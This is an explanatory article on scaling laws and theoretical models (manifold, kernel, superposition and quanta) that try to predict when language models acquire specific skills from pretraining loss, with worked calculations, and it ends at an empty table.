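# Theoretical models linking pretraining loss to specific downstream capabilities

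## What scaling laws predict and what they leave out

A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that relates a language model's average prediction error to the model's size, the amount of training text and the amount of computing used. Developers fit these formulas on small models and use them to estimate a large model's error before they pay to train it. The estimates are often very accurate, but developers cannot tell from them whether the finished model will write working code or plan a chemical synthesis. Researchers have proposed theories that link average error to specific abilities like these. Some start from the statistics of text, others from small artificial learning problems or from the test scores of existing models. Predicting these abilities matters outside the laboratory because companies and governments would like to know before a training run whether the resulting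 model could be dangerous.

### Loss, in nats

A language model is trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The cross-entropy loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. For example, if the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 after "The capital of France is", the loss on that token is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22 nats. If the probability were 0.01, the loss would be about 4.6 nats.

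Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on a large and varied body of text. The pretraining loss is the average loss per token on text held out from training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that this loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponents are small, so doubling the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) multiplied the loss by about 0.95.

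### The Chinchilla law

The formula that most later work starts from is two years younger. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted one expression to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

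E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. A loss of 1.69 nats is equivalent to guessing among about 5.4 equally likely tokens (e^1.69). The term A/N^α is the penalty for using a network of limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it for a limited time on a limited sample. Together, these two terms are the reducible loss, the part that better models can remove. For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test its conclusions, they are 0.084 and 0.163 nats, which brings the total loss, including E, to about 1.94 nats.

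The published constants contain an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a plot in the original paper and refitted the formula. They found that the original optimiser had stopped too early and that rounding had made the fit worse still. Their values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With the unrounded values, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97 nats, within 2% of the old figure, but the reducible part drops by about a third, from 0.25 nats to 0.16. This is a problem for any theory that reasons from the reducible loss, because its results can depend heavily on which fit it uses, even when the fits closely agree on the total loss.

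To turn the formula into a forecast from computing power one needs a price list. Kaplan and colleagues supply the usual one. Running the network forward costs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token, so 2 FLOP (floating-point operations). The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much. The sum is 6, and training compute is therefore roughly

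C = 6ND

For Chinchilla, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a detailed count for six models was between 0.99 and 1.10 times the shortcut's estimate.

At a fixed compute budget C, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where 1% more parameters would reduce it by as much as 1% more tokens, or αA/N^α = βB/D^β. With the refitted constants, both sides are about 0.028 for Chinchilla, so its 20 tokens per parameter are almost exactly optimal. With the constants as first published, the data side is much larger, and the formula recommends about 70 tokens per parameter rather than the 20 used for Chinchilla. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) reran the fit under three interpretations of the original parameter counts, which were ambiguous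 by up to 15.2%, and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time.

The rule of twenty training tokens per parameter is meant only to minimize loss for a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers often deliberately go far past this ratio, because a small model trained for longer takes little compute to run afterwards.

### How good the forecasts of loss are

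OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known case. Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on an internal codebase that was not in the training data. The prediction was based on models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute, and it was highly accurate. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the model page for one of a family of research models, provides a newer, more open example. The developers preregistered a forecast for their largest run, which had 25 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens and 10^23 FLOP. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 1/300 of the run's compute.

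These successes depend on careful training. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws on models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. With 4 settings they could see no law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was visible but extrapolated weakly, and it became accurate only with 256. Poor tuning is one reason early studies disagreed. Hoffmann and colleagues report that the 2020 work recommended using a tenfold increase in compute mostly for a larger model, 5.5 times the size with only 1.8 times the tokens, whereas they recommended increasing both by the same factor. They attribute part of the difference to the earlier team's fixed learning-rate schedule.

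So a scaling law is an empirical regularity of well-run training, and a developer who keeps the recipe steady can trust it quite far.

### Why a rare skill leaves no trace

Suppose that a model acquires a skill that matters on one token in ten million. On those tokens the skill saves 2 nats, which is a lot: it multiplies the probability of the right token by more than seven, from 0.1 to 0.74 for example. The effect on the mean loss is

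2 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0000002 nats

A skill that lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in ten million lowers the average loss by only 0.0000002 nats, which is too little to detect in a fitted curve. The best published forecast has an error of about 0.2%. On a loss of about 2 nats, that is 0.004 nats, or twenty thousand times the skill's effect. By the Chinchilla law, adding half a million parameters to a model of 70 billion would lower the loss by as much as the skill does. To match the forecast error, the skill would have to lower the loss by 2 nats on one token in every 500.

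A skill that comes up once in ten million tokens would still appear 140,000 times in 1.4 trillion tokens of training data, which may be enough to learn it. Its effect on the mean loss doesn't reflect its importance, because the mean weights every token equally. A token in a dangerous laboratory procedure counts as much as a comma in a product review.

Tokens also contribute unevenly to the mean loss in real models. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens for Pythia, a series of open models of different sizes. Losses near zero were by far the most common but contributed very little to the mean. Most of it came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 7 nats). With scaling, the loss on some tokens fell abruptly at one model size, while the loss on many more fell gradually. The mean doesn't show these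 differences. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise objects that average validation loss "averages away token-level loss changes", and describes a forecasting method that uses the token-level losses as input instead.

Finer measurement helps forecasters who already know which tokens to examine. It doesn't help them predict a skill nobody has thought of, because they won't have set aside the text that would reveal it.

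### Emergence

Loss falls smoothly with scale, but skills improve unevenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named this mismatch in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which calls an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a graph of score against training compute, the score for such an ability stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance.

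In one test, models received a couple of worked examples and then a new problem in three-digit addition or subtraction, or two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 series scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, the scale of its 13-billion-parameter version. Google's LaMDA series made the same jump at about 10^23 FLOP and 68 billion parameters. The two families were trained in broadly the same way but learned arithmetic at scales several times apart, so a forecast based on compute alone would have been wrong about when at least one of them would learn it.

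In a second case from the same work, the largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same general kind of architecture and the same objective, but more training compute (about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP).

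Wei and colleagues also examined the loss on the correct answers for six emergent tasks and found that it was already falling in small models whose scores had not yet improved. This finding is relevant to the dispute over how far emergence is an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, but they could not use it to predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

There may be no single scale at which a capability appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) builds on a finding that models of the same size, trained from different random starting points, either solve certain tasks reliably or fail them entirely. The share that succeed rises with model size. A forecast for such tasks should therefore give a probability of success at each scale, and one failed training run is weak evidence about the next.

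### From compute to harm

Forecasting danger requires predicting loss from training compute, task scores from loss, and harm in the world from task scores. Scaling laws provide the first of these predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, similarly states that aggregate loss is predictable before training, but that abrupt transitions break the same kind of extrapolation for individual capabilities.

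Loss predicts task scores only loosely. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and the scaling law predicts that Chinchilla's loss is only 0.03 to 0.06 nats lower, depending on whose constants one uses. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Hoffmann and colleagues measured 60.0% for Gopher and 67.6% for Chinchilla. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, the same in two, and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. The difference in loss could not have predicted that pattern. Toxicity hardly changed. In 25,000 unprompted samples from each model, an automatic classifier gave average toxicity scores of 0.081 for Gopher and 0.087 for Chinchilla.

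Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. But they also rely on a finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even if their architectures differ. If that holds up, loss determines what a model can do, and a developer could learn what capabilities come with a given loss by testing any model that has reached it. This method cannot be used for a loss that no model has reached yet.

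How a task score relates to harm depends on factors that training curves don't measure. A high score on a chemistry exam does not show that a malicious user could obtain the materials or carry out the work, and a low score may only reflect poor prompting. Post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pretraining), tools and safeguards also change what the model will do when asked. Rules that attach legal duties to an amount of training compute rest on the assumption that loss predicts task scores and that task scores predict harm.

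In early 2020, when the first scaling laws had just been published, a forecaster could have made a reasonable estimate of the loss of a model trained with 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The forecaster could not have told from the formulas that such a model might begin to do three-digit sums. That would have required treating arithmetic as a separate skill and knowing how often text calls for it, how much learning it reduces the loss, and how large a network or how many examples it takes to learn. Any theory that leads from loss to capability has to assume some of these things and derive the others. For each theory, we should therefore ask what a forecaster must know in advance to predict a specific skill and the scale at which it appears.

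## Derivations of scaling exponents from the structure of data

Fitted exponents describe how fast loss falls but don't explain why. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists at least three competing explanations and describes the causes as poorly understood. Researchers have since added more. Most of these explanations derive the exponent from a measurable property of the data, so if one of them is correct, a forecaster could estimate the exponent before training by measuring that property.

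### Cutting up the data manifold

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat a network as approximating a smooth function. A passage of text enters the network as thousands of numbers, but the prediction may depend on far fewer combinations of them. Sharma and Kaplan assume that the network maps its inputs onto a d-dimensional surface, the data manifold, and that the right answer varies smoothly across it.

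Take the simplest manifold, a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and divide it into small cubes of side s. There are s^(−d) of them. If the network spends a fixed number of parameters on each, the number of parameters N is proportional to s^(−d), and therefore

s ∝ N^(−1/d)

Suppose first that the network outputs one constant value in each small cube. A smooth function changes by an amount proportional to s across the cube, so the squared error is proportional to s², or N^(−2/d). Networks with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on and replace negative ones with zero, can do better because their outputs are piecewise linear. A linear piece can match the function's slope as well as its value, which leaves an error proportional to s². Squaring this gives

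L ∝ s⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d)

The same exponent holds for cross-entropy, because its excess over the entropy of the text grows as the square of the error in the predicted probabilities when the errors are small. The scaling exponent α is therefore about 4/d. Halving s takes 2^d times as many parameters and lowers the reducible loss by a factor of 16, so in high dimensions the loss falls slowly over many orders of magnitude in parameter count.

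The formula works well where the experimenters control the dimension. Sharma and Kaplan had a random "teacher" network compute a function of 2 to 19 inputs and trained "student" networks of many sizes to copy it. They estimated d from the distances between each point in the students' final layer and its nearest neighbours, which become more similar as the dimension increases. The estimate was almost exactly 4/α. In a further test, the teacher added together two separate functions, one of three inputs and one of six. The students' exponent matched the one expected for the six-input function alone. The loss on an easy component can therefore fall much faster than the total loss without affecting the exponent, which suggests that the exponent is a poor guide to specific skills.

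For language, Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 implies that the dimension d is 4/0.076, or about 53. Sharma and Kaplan measured the dimension in a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using 10,000 internal vectors from the ends of different texts, and got more than 90. Their method is fairly accurate only up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimates larger ones, so the true value may be even higher. The actual loss falls faster than a dimension of 90 would predict, since that would give an exponent of 0.044.

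Sharma and Kaplan consider this consistent with the theory, because the derivation gives only a minimum for the exponent. The exponent can be larger if the function has special structure that makes it easier to approximate. But a minimum only weakly predicts the actual exponent. Sharma and Kaplan also found a dimension of only about 7 within a single passage, and suggest that one dimension may not describe text well.

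The figure of 53 is also problematic because Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no constant term for the unpredictability of text, whereas the derivation applies only to the loss above that constant. The Chinchilla law includes the constant, and its α of 0.34 implies a dimension of about 12, which makes the gap between the theory and the measurement much wider.

### Learning modes in order of size

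The second derivation breaks the error into parts. Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new input from the training answers, weighted using a similarity function called the kernel. A very wide network trained under certain conditions is equivalent to kernel regression with a kernel that depends only on the network's architecture. Any kernel has a set of modes, or basic patterns over the inputs, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the kernel weights it. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, for example, the modes are waves, and the slowly varying ones typically have the largest eigenvalues.

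Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived an approximate learning curve for each mode. If v_i is the share of the target function's variance that lies in mode i, and λ_i is the mode's eigenvalue, one can rearrange their result as

E_i = v_i × (κ / (κ + λ_i))² × a factor common to all modes

The total error is the sum of the mode errors E_i. Each E_i barely falls while the threshold κ is far above λ_i, and nearly vanishes once κ is far below it. Since κ falls as the training set grows, the network learns modes with large eigenvalues first. Without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the number of training examples D equals the sum of λ_i/(λ_i + κ) over all modes, which is roughly the number of modes with eigenvalues above κ. So a network trained on D examples has learned approximately the first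 D modes.

A power law in the eigenvalues now produces a power law in the loss. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, assume that λ_i = i^(−(1+α)) and that the target draws on all modes with random weights of the same typical size. The variance in each mode is then proportional to its eigenvalue, and the loss is the sum over the modes not yet learned:

L(D) ∝ Σ_{i>D} i^(−(1+α)) ≈ D^(−α)/α

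With α = 0.5, for example, the sum is about 0.2 after 100 modes and 0.02 after 10,000. The exponent is the same if the number of parameters replaces D. Bahri and colleagues also connect this result to the manifold through the eigenvalues of a smooth kernel, which must fall at a minimum rate that depends on the manifold's dimension d. For typical kernels with eigenvalues that fall at this minimum rate, α is proportional to 1/d.

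These exponents describe how loss falls as the bottleneck, either data or model size, grows. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) explains that if the other one grows instead, the loss approaches a plateau with an exponent of 1, whatever the structure of the data. That exponent therefore doesn't indicate what the model is learning.

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, looked for the required spectrum in real data. They took Wikipedia text, converted each token to GPT-2's 768-number embedding, and computed the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. From about the tenth eigenvalue on, these followed an approximate power law. The team then built a model in which a random linear map turns a very large set of hidden features into N usable ones, and a linear regression on D examples learns from those. Its loss closely fits

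L = L₀ × (1/N + 1/D)^α

where α comes from the spectrum. The best policy in this model is to increase N and D by the same factor, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for language models. The power law stops when N or D exceeds the number of hidden features. Maloney and colleagues can set that number in their model, but they leave its value for natural text open.

### Superposition and the statistics of text

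Newer derivations address language models more directly. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) starts from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. With weak superposition, the network represents only the most frequent features, and the loss is the total frequency of the rest. This total is again the tail of a sum, so it follows a power law if the frequencies do. Theories of discrete skills derive their power laws similarly. With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the loss is proportional to 1/m even if the feature frequencies do not follow a power law.

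This predicts an exponent of 1 in the network's width m, without any fitting. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a measured exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 in open-weight language models, which is close to 1 but below it by more than twice the stated error. If developers increase depth in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows roughly as the cube of the width, so an exponent of 1 in width becomes about 1/3 in parameters, very near the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34.

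The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. The same review notes that the supporting measurements concern the language-model head, the last step that turns internal vectors into token probabilities. They do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that the loss also depends on how unequal the feature frequencies are, because the representation adapts to them. However, it cites further experiments on language models that support the 1/m law.

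Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent for training data from two properties of a body of text. The first is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as context grows. The gap between H_n, the unpredictability of the next token given the previous n tokens, and its limit shrinks as n^(−γ). The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, which they describe as n^(−β).

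With D training tokens, random sampling noise in these correlations is about D^(−1/2). A model can detect a correlation at distance n only if n^(−β) exceeds the noise, so its useful context extends to about

n* = D^(1/(2β))

Assuming that the model quickly learns to use everything within this range, its reducible loss is what the missing context would have contributed, or (n*)^(−γ). Substituting for n* gives

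L − H_∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written children's stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, giving a predicted exponent of 0.185. At that rate, ten times as much data removes about 35% of the reducible loss. For Wikipedia text they measured γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94, giving a predicted exponent of 0.141. They then trained GPT-2-style models on increasing amounts of each text, and the loss curves matched both predictions within the margins of error.

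No parameter in this theory comes from fitting the loss curve against data size. But one can't measure γ by counting, because long contexts almost never repeat, so the team estimated it from the losses of trained models at different context lengths. A forecaster would therefore need at least one well-trained model first. The tests reached a useful context of only a few tens of tokens, and the team says it is an open question whether the theory holds for trillions of training tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

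Loss may follow a power law even when the data does not. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds power-law losses on synthetic data without explicit power-law structure, such as random walks on graphs. If quite different mechanisms can produce the same kind of curve, predicting the correct exponent is only modest evidence for a proposed mechanism.

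### Exchanging chemistry and baseball

Even if one of these derivations is exactly right, a forecaster couldn't use it to predict when a model will learn chemistry. In the kernel account, if mode 1,000 carried knowledge of chemistry and mode 1,000,000 carried knowledge of baseball, the network would learn chemistry from about a thousand examples and baseball from about a million. If the two subjects were swapped, with the eigenvalue and variance at each position unchanged, every term in the sum would stay the same size. The total loss at every amount of data, and therefore the exponent, would also stay the same, but the network would need a thousand times as much data to learn chemistry.

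Real skills would be spread over many modes, but the argument holds for any reshuffling that leaves the sizes unchanged. Even a perfect measurement of the whole loss curve could not distinguish the two cases.

The other derivations don't account for subject matter either. Sharma and Kaplan weight all their small cubes equally, whatever text lies in them. The average overlap of 1/m is the same for any pair of random directions. Cagnetta and colleagues pool their correlations over the whole corpus. Maloney and colleagues give every hidden feature a random weight in the task, and acknowledge that they have not modelled the eigenvectors, which would specify what each mode represents.

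An experiment on images supports the same conclusion. Bahri and colleagues merged the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 image dataset into broader categories. This changed the networks' performance but had no visible effect on the exponent, while adding noise to the images in a related dataset changed the exponent considerably. Bahri and colleagues suggest that the networks were largely learning the structure of the inputs rather than that of the particular task. This support is only indirect, since merging classes is different from exchanging modes.

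### A learning curve for each task

A defender of kernel theory can reply that the exponent only summarizes the full theory, which has a learning curve for every mode and treats a task as a mixture of modes. Anyone who knew the mixture could add up the curves to predict the task's error at any amount of data.

The reply is mathematically correct, and its curves for individual modes are more abrupt than the total loss curve. With α = 0.1 and no regularisation, the formula implies that the error on a mode in the power-law range falls from 90% to 10% of its unlearned value as the training set grows about 29-fold, while the total loss falls by only about 28%. A task that depends on a few neighbouring modes could therefore improve quite suddenly without anything unusual appearing in the loss curve.

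Bordelon and colleagues did this calculation for 8,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They computed the modes of a three-layer network's kernel on the images and projected the correct labels onto those modes, which gave the v_i. The predicted total error matched the error of both kernel regression and a trained neural network. The calculation required labels for all the images, including those outside the training sample. A forecaster would likewise need examples of the task with correct answers.

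The calculation is much harder for language. The kernel matrix for 8,000 images has 64 million entries, whereas one for Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens would have about 2 × 10^24, so a forecaster would have to work from a sample, which might miss the rare modes that matter. The kernel would also have to stay fixed during training. Cagnetta and colleagues argue that theories with fixed features offer limited guidance for language models, because these models learn new features, such as syntax, during training. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, likewise warns that theorems about networks whose features barely change may not explain how features form. Maloney and colleagues suspect that feature learning is inessential to scaling laws, since their model reproduces the laws without it. Even if they are right about the total loss, a changing kernel could alter which tasks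 a network learns first.

For language, the published work covers parts of this calculation. Maloney and colleagues measured eigenvalues for Wikipedia text but did not project any task onto the modes. Cagnetta and colleagues obtained a learning curve for each context length and found that a single rescaled curve describes them all. The data needed to start using a token n places back grows as n^(2β), so on Wikipedia text a dependency twice as long takes about 3.7 times as much data. This result predicts one aspect of ability from the statistics of text, but the prediction is the same for a chemistry question and a baseball question if they depend on equally distant words.

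## The quantization model: skills learned one at a time

In the kernel account, the terms of the loss have sizes but no fixed subject matter, so swapping the terms for chemistry and baseball would not change the loss curve. The quantization model ties each term to a skill. It treats a network's knowledge as a list of separate skills, each of which the network either has or lacks, ordered by how often they are needed to predict text. Someone who knew how often a particular piece of chemistry is needed could then estimate when a model would learn it.

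### Three hypotheses and a sum

Michaud and colleagues call each item on the list a quantum (plural quanta), after Max Planck's packets of energy. A quantum can be a fact, an algorithm such as addition, or some other basic skill. Their first hypothesis is that prediction breaks down into quanta, and that a model's performance depends only on which ones it has learned. They also suppose that some quanta reduce the loss more than others and that well-trained networks learn the most useful ones first, so that a bigger model or a longer training run gets further down the same list. Finally, they suppose that the frequencies at which the quanta are used in predicting text follow a power law.

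Number the quanta from the most used to the least used. The probability that a random token depends on quantum k is then

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that every token depends on exactly one quantum, and that the average loss on such a token is b before the network learns the quantum and a afterwards. A network with the first n quanta has the loss

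L_n = a + (b − a) × Σ_{k>n} p_k

The sum is the share of tokens whose quantum the network still lacks. Replacing it with an integral gives

L_n − a ≈ (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) × n^(−α)

This is the same kind of tail as in the kernel derivation, with skills in place of modes. Real skills will not all reduce the loss by the same amount, but Michaud and colleagues tried other assumptions, for example that the loss on an unlearned quantum is −ln p_k, and still got a power law with at most a logarithmic correction.

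If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the exponent for parameters is α. For data, suppose that the network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. A training set of D tokens contains about D × p_k examples of quantum k, so the last quantum learned is the one for which D × p_n = τ. Solving for n gives

n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)), and therefore L − a ∝ D^(−α/(1+α))

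The model therefore predicts a smaller exponent for data than for parameters. The Chinchilla law's parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, and the published value was 0.28. Michaud and colleagues noted that this was slightly closer to their prediction than to the equal exponents that some other theories imply, but they found the exponents from past studies too messy to settle the matter. The corrected Chinchilla fit removes this modest support. Its parameter exponent of 0.35 implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37, which is larger than the parameter exponent.

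### Hutter's memorizer and Brill's clusters

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, had already derived the data exponent from an even simpler learner. Each example carries one feature, which occurs with probability θ_i and completely determines the correct label. The learner stores every pair of feature and label, and makes an error only when it meets a feature for the first time. Its expected error after n examples is

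Σ_i θ_i (1 − θ_i)^n

Here θ_i is the chance that the next example contains feature i, and (1 − θ_i)^n is the chance that none of the first n examples did. Most of the error comes from features with a probability near 1/n, since the learner has almost certainly seen the much more common ones. If θ_i is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the error falls as n^(−α/(1+α)), as in the later model.

Hutter also found that the error falls exponentially when there is a fixed number of equally common features, and as 1/n when feature frequencies decline exponentially. Both are much faster than in language models. The small exponents seen in practice therefore require a long tail of rare features, and Hutter conjectures that any explanation of them requires data of unbounded complexity.

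In Hutter's model, one example is enough to learn a feature, so whether the learner has seen a given rare feature is largely luck. This makes individual learning curves noisy. Michaud and colleagues point out that a high threshold reduces the noise. If a skill needs 1,000 examples and the expected number in the training data is 1,000, the actual number will usually be within about 30 of that. A forecaster who knew the frequency and the threshold could then predict quite precisely when the model would learn the skill.

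*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives both the quantization model and Sharma and Kaplan's manifold theory, which has no discrete skills, from one model of the data. It uses percolation theory, which studies how randomly linked points join into clusters. Below a critical density of links, the points form many separate clusters. In Brill's model, these clusters are subtasks whose sizes follow a power law, and Brill identifies them with quanta. Above the critical density, a single cluster dominates the data, and the network has to approximate a function across it, as in the manifold theory. Loss follows a power law in both regimes.

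Brill tested this on artificial datasets made from percolation simulations, so the results don't show which side of the threshold natural text is on. This matters a great deal for forecasting because, if text is above the threshold, there may be no separate skills to count, and forecasters couldn't tell this from the shape of the loss curve.

### Tokens in the Pythia models

Michaud and colleagues ran a test on real text using seven Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the embedding tables that convert tokens to and from vectors. The mean loss of the six smallest models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The team excluded the largest model from this estimate because it did not fit the curve well.

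An α of 0.083 implies a very long tail of skills. By the formula, a model that had learned the million most used quanta would still lack the one it needed on about 30% of tokens, and halving the reducible loss would take about 4,200 times as many quanta. The same α implies that loss should fall during training with an exponent of 0.077. The team measured 0.037 to 0.06, so the Pythia models improved more slowly during training than the theory predicts.

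The simple picture also does not explain why the loss on many tokens fell gradually as models grew. Michaud and colleagues account for this with two terms from genetics. A monogenic token depends on one quantum, so its loss should drop at a single model size, while a polygenic token depends on many quanta, so its loss falls at several sizes. A benchmark may likewise improve suddenly if it needs only one quantum, or several that are close together on the list, and gradually if its quanta are far apart.

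The derivation assumed that every token is monogenic, but it can work without that assumption. If the savings from several quanta add up, the mean loss is still a sum over quanta of frequency times average saving, and it follows a power law if those products do. However, dropping the assumption weakens the evidence for the quanta themselves. In the January essay *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, Michaud (2026) worries that the polygenic reading adds epicycles, the extra circles ancient astronomers used to make an Earth-centred theory fit the observed motions of the planets.

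The comparison seems apt, because choosing how many quanta act on a token and where they are on the list can reproduce almost any curve that falls with scale. A gradual curve therefore can't count against the hypothesis. An abrupt one isn't strong evidence for it either, because the team trained only one model of each size, and some of the drops could be differences between runs. Michaud and colleagues called the discreteness of everything a model learns their riskiest assumption, and conceded that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. Finding the quanta without looking at the loss curves would provide better evidence.

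### Sorting tokens by their gradients

The team tried to do this with gradients. The gradient for a token lists how the loss on that token responds to a small change in each parameter. If a network uses the same internal mechanism to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions. The team took 10,000 tokens on which the smallest Pythia model had a loss below 0.1 nats, leaving out those it could have copied from an earlier occurrence of the same phrase. They measured the angle between the gradients of every pair and used a standard clustering algorithm to group the tokens by these angles.

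Many, but not all, of the clusters made sense. One contained tokens that continue a numerical sequence, whatever the numbers were. Another, from a small model trained on children's stories, contained the commas that follow phrases like "One day".

If each cluster is a quantum, its size shows how often that quantum comes up in text. The team ranked the clusters by size and plotted size against rank on logarithmic scales. The exponent of 0.083 predicts a slope of −1.08, and the measured slope between ranks 100 and 1,000 was −1.24. They estimate the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and consider the result roughly compatible with the theory.

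The measured slope of −1.24 is compatible with quite different values of α. Taking α from the Chinchilla law, which separates out the unpredictability of text, gives a predicted slope of −1.34, which is closer to the measurement than −1.08 is. The method also failed a check on an artificial task (multitask sparse parity), returning a slope of about −1.1 when the team had set it at −1.4. It also assumes that tokens are monogenic, since each token can belong to only one cluster. The team chose tokens with very low losses partly because they expected more of these to be monogenic, which helps but makes the sample less representative.

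### A loss law for repeated text

The quantization model is now also relevant to developers because compute is growing faster than the supply of text, so they may have to train on the same text many times. The Chinchilla law adds separate penalties for limited model size and limited text, so it predicts that extra text lowers the loss of small and large models by the same amount. But if the quantization model is right, extra text helps little when a network has no room for more quanta.

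Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, turn this idea, which they credit to Michaud's essay, into a formula. With N parameters and U tokens of distinct text, the number of quanta learned is n = 1 / (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α))), and the loss is

L(N, U) = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

Under the quanta law, whichever is scarcer, parameters or data, limits how much the other helps. Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, and tuned the number of passes over the data for each combination. As this law implies, larger models benefited more from extra text. They then fitted each law to the runs with up to 300 million tokens and used it to predict the loss of the five runs with 400 million. The typical error was 0.031 nats for the Chinchilla law and 0.015 for the quanta law. Their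 SoftQ version, which adds a constant for how sharply the bottleneck shifts from parameters to data, reduced the error to 0.006.

This is good evidence that parameters and data limit learning jointly, but much weaker evidence for discrete skills, because Maloney and colleagues' linear regression, which has no such skills, produces the very similar factor (1/N + 1/D)^α. It is also doubtful that the fit holds for much larger runs. Its constant E is only 0.306 nats, compared with 1.69 and 1.82 in the two Chinchilla fits. The texts differ, but such a large gap suggests that experiments this small can't estimate the constant reliably.

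SoftQ's fitted exponent for data, 0.125, corresponds to an α of about 0.14. There are now three estimates of α, which is supposed to describe how often text uses different skills: 0.083, 0.14 and 0.34. A forecast about a single skill hardly depends on which estimate is right, as long as the forecaster knows how often text uses that skill.

### From frequency to compute

Suppose a skill helps on a fraction p of tokens and a network needs τ examples to learn it. The network will learn the skill after about D = τ/p tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20, and the rule C = 6ND gives

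C = 0.3 × (τ/p)²

A skill that helps on one token in a billion and takes 1,000 examples to learn requires 10^12 training tokens. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on that many tokens takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A skill ten times rarer requires ten times as many tokens and, at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, ten times as many parameters, so learning it takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens would have contained about 1,400 examples of the more common skill, enough to learn it, but only 140 of the rarer one.

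| Tokens per use of the skill | Examples needed | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
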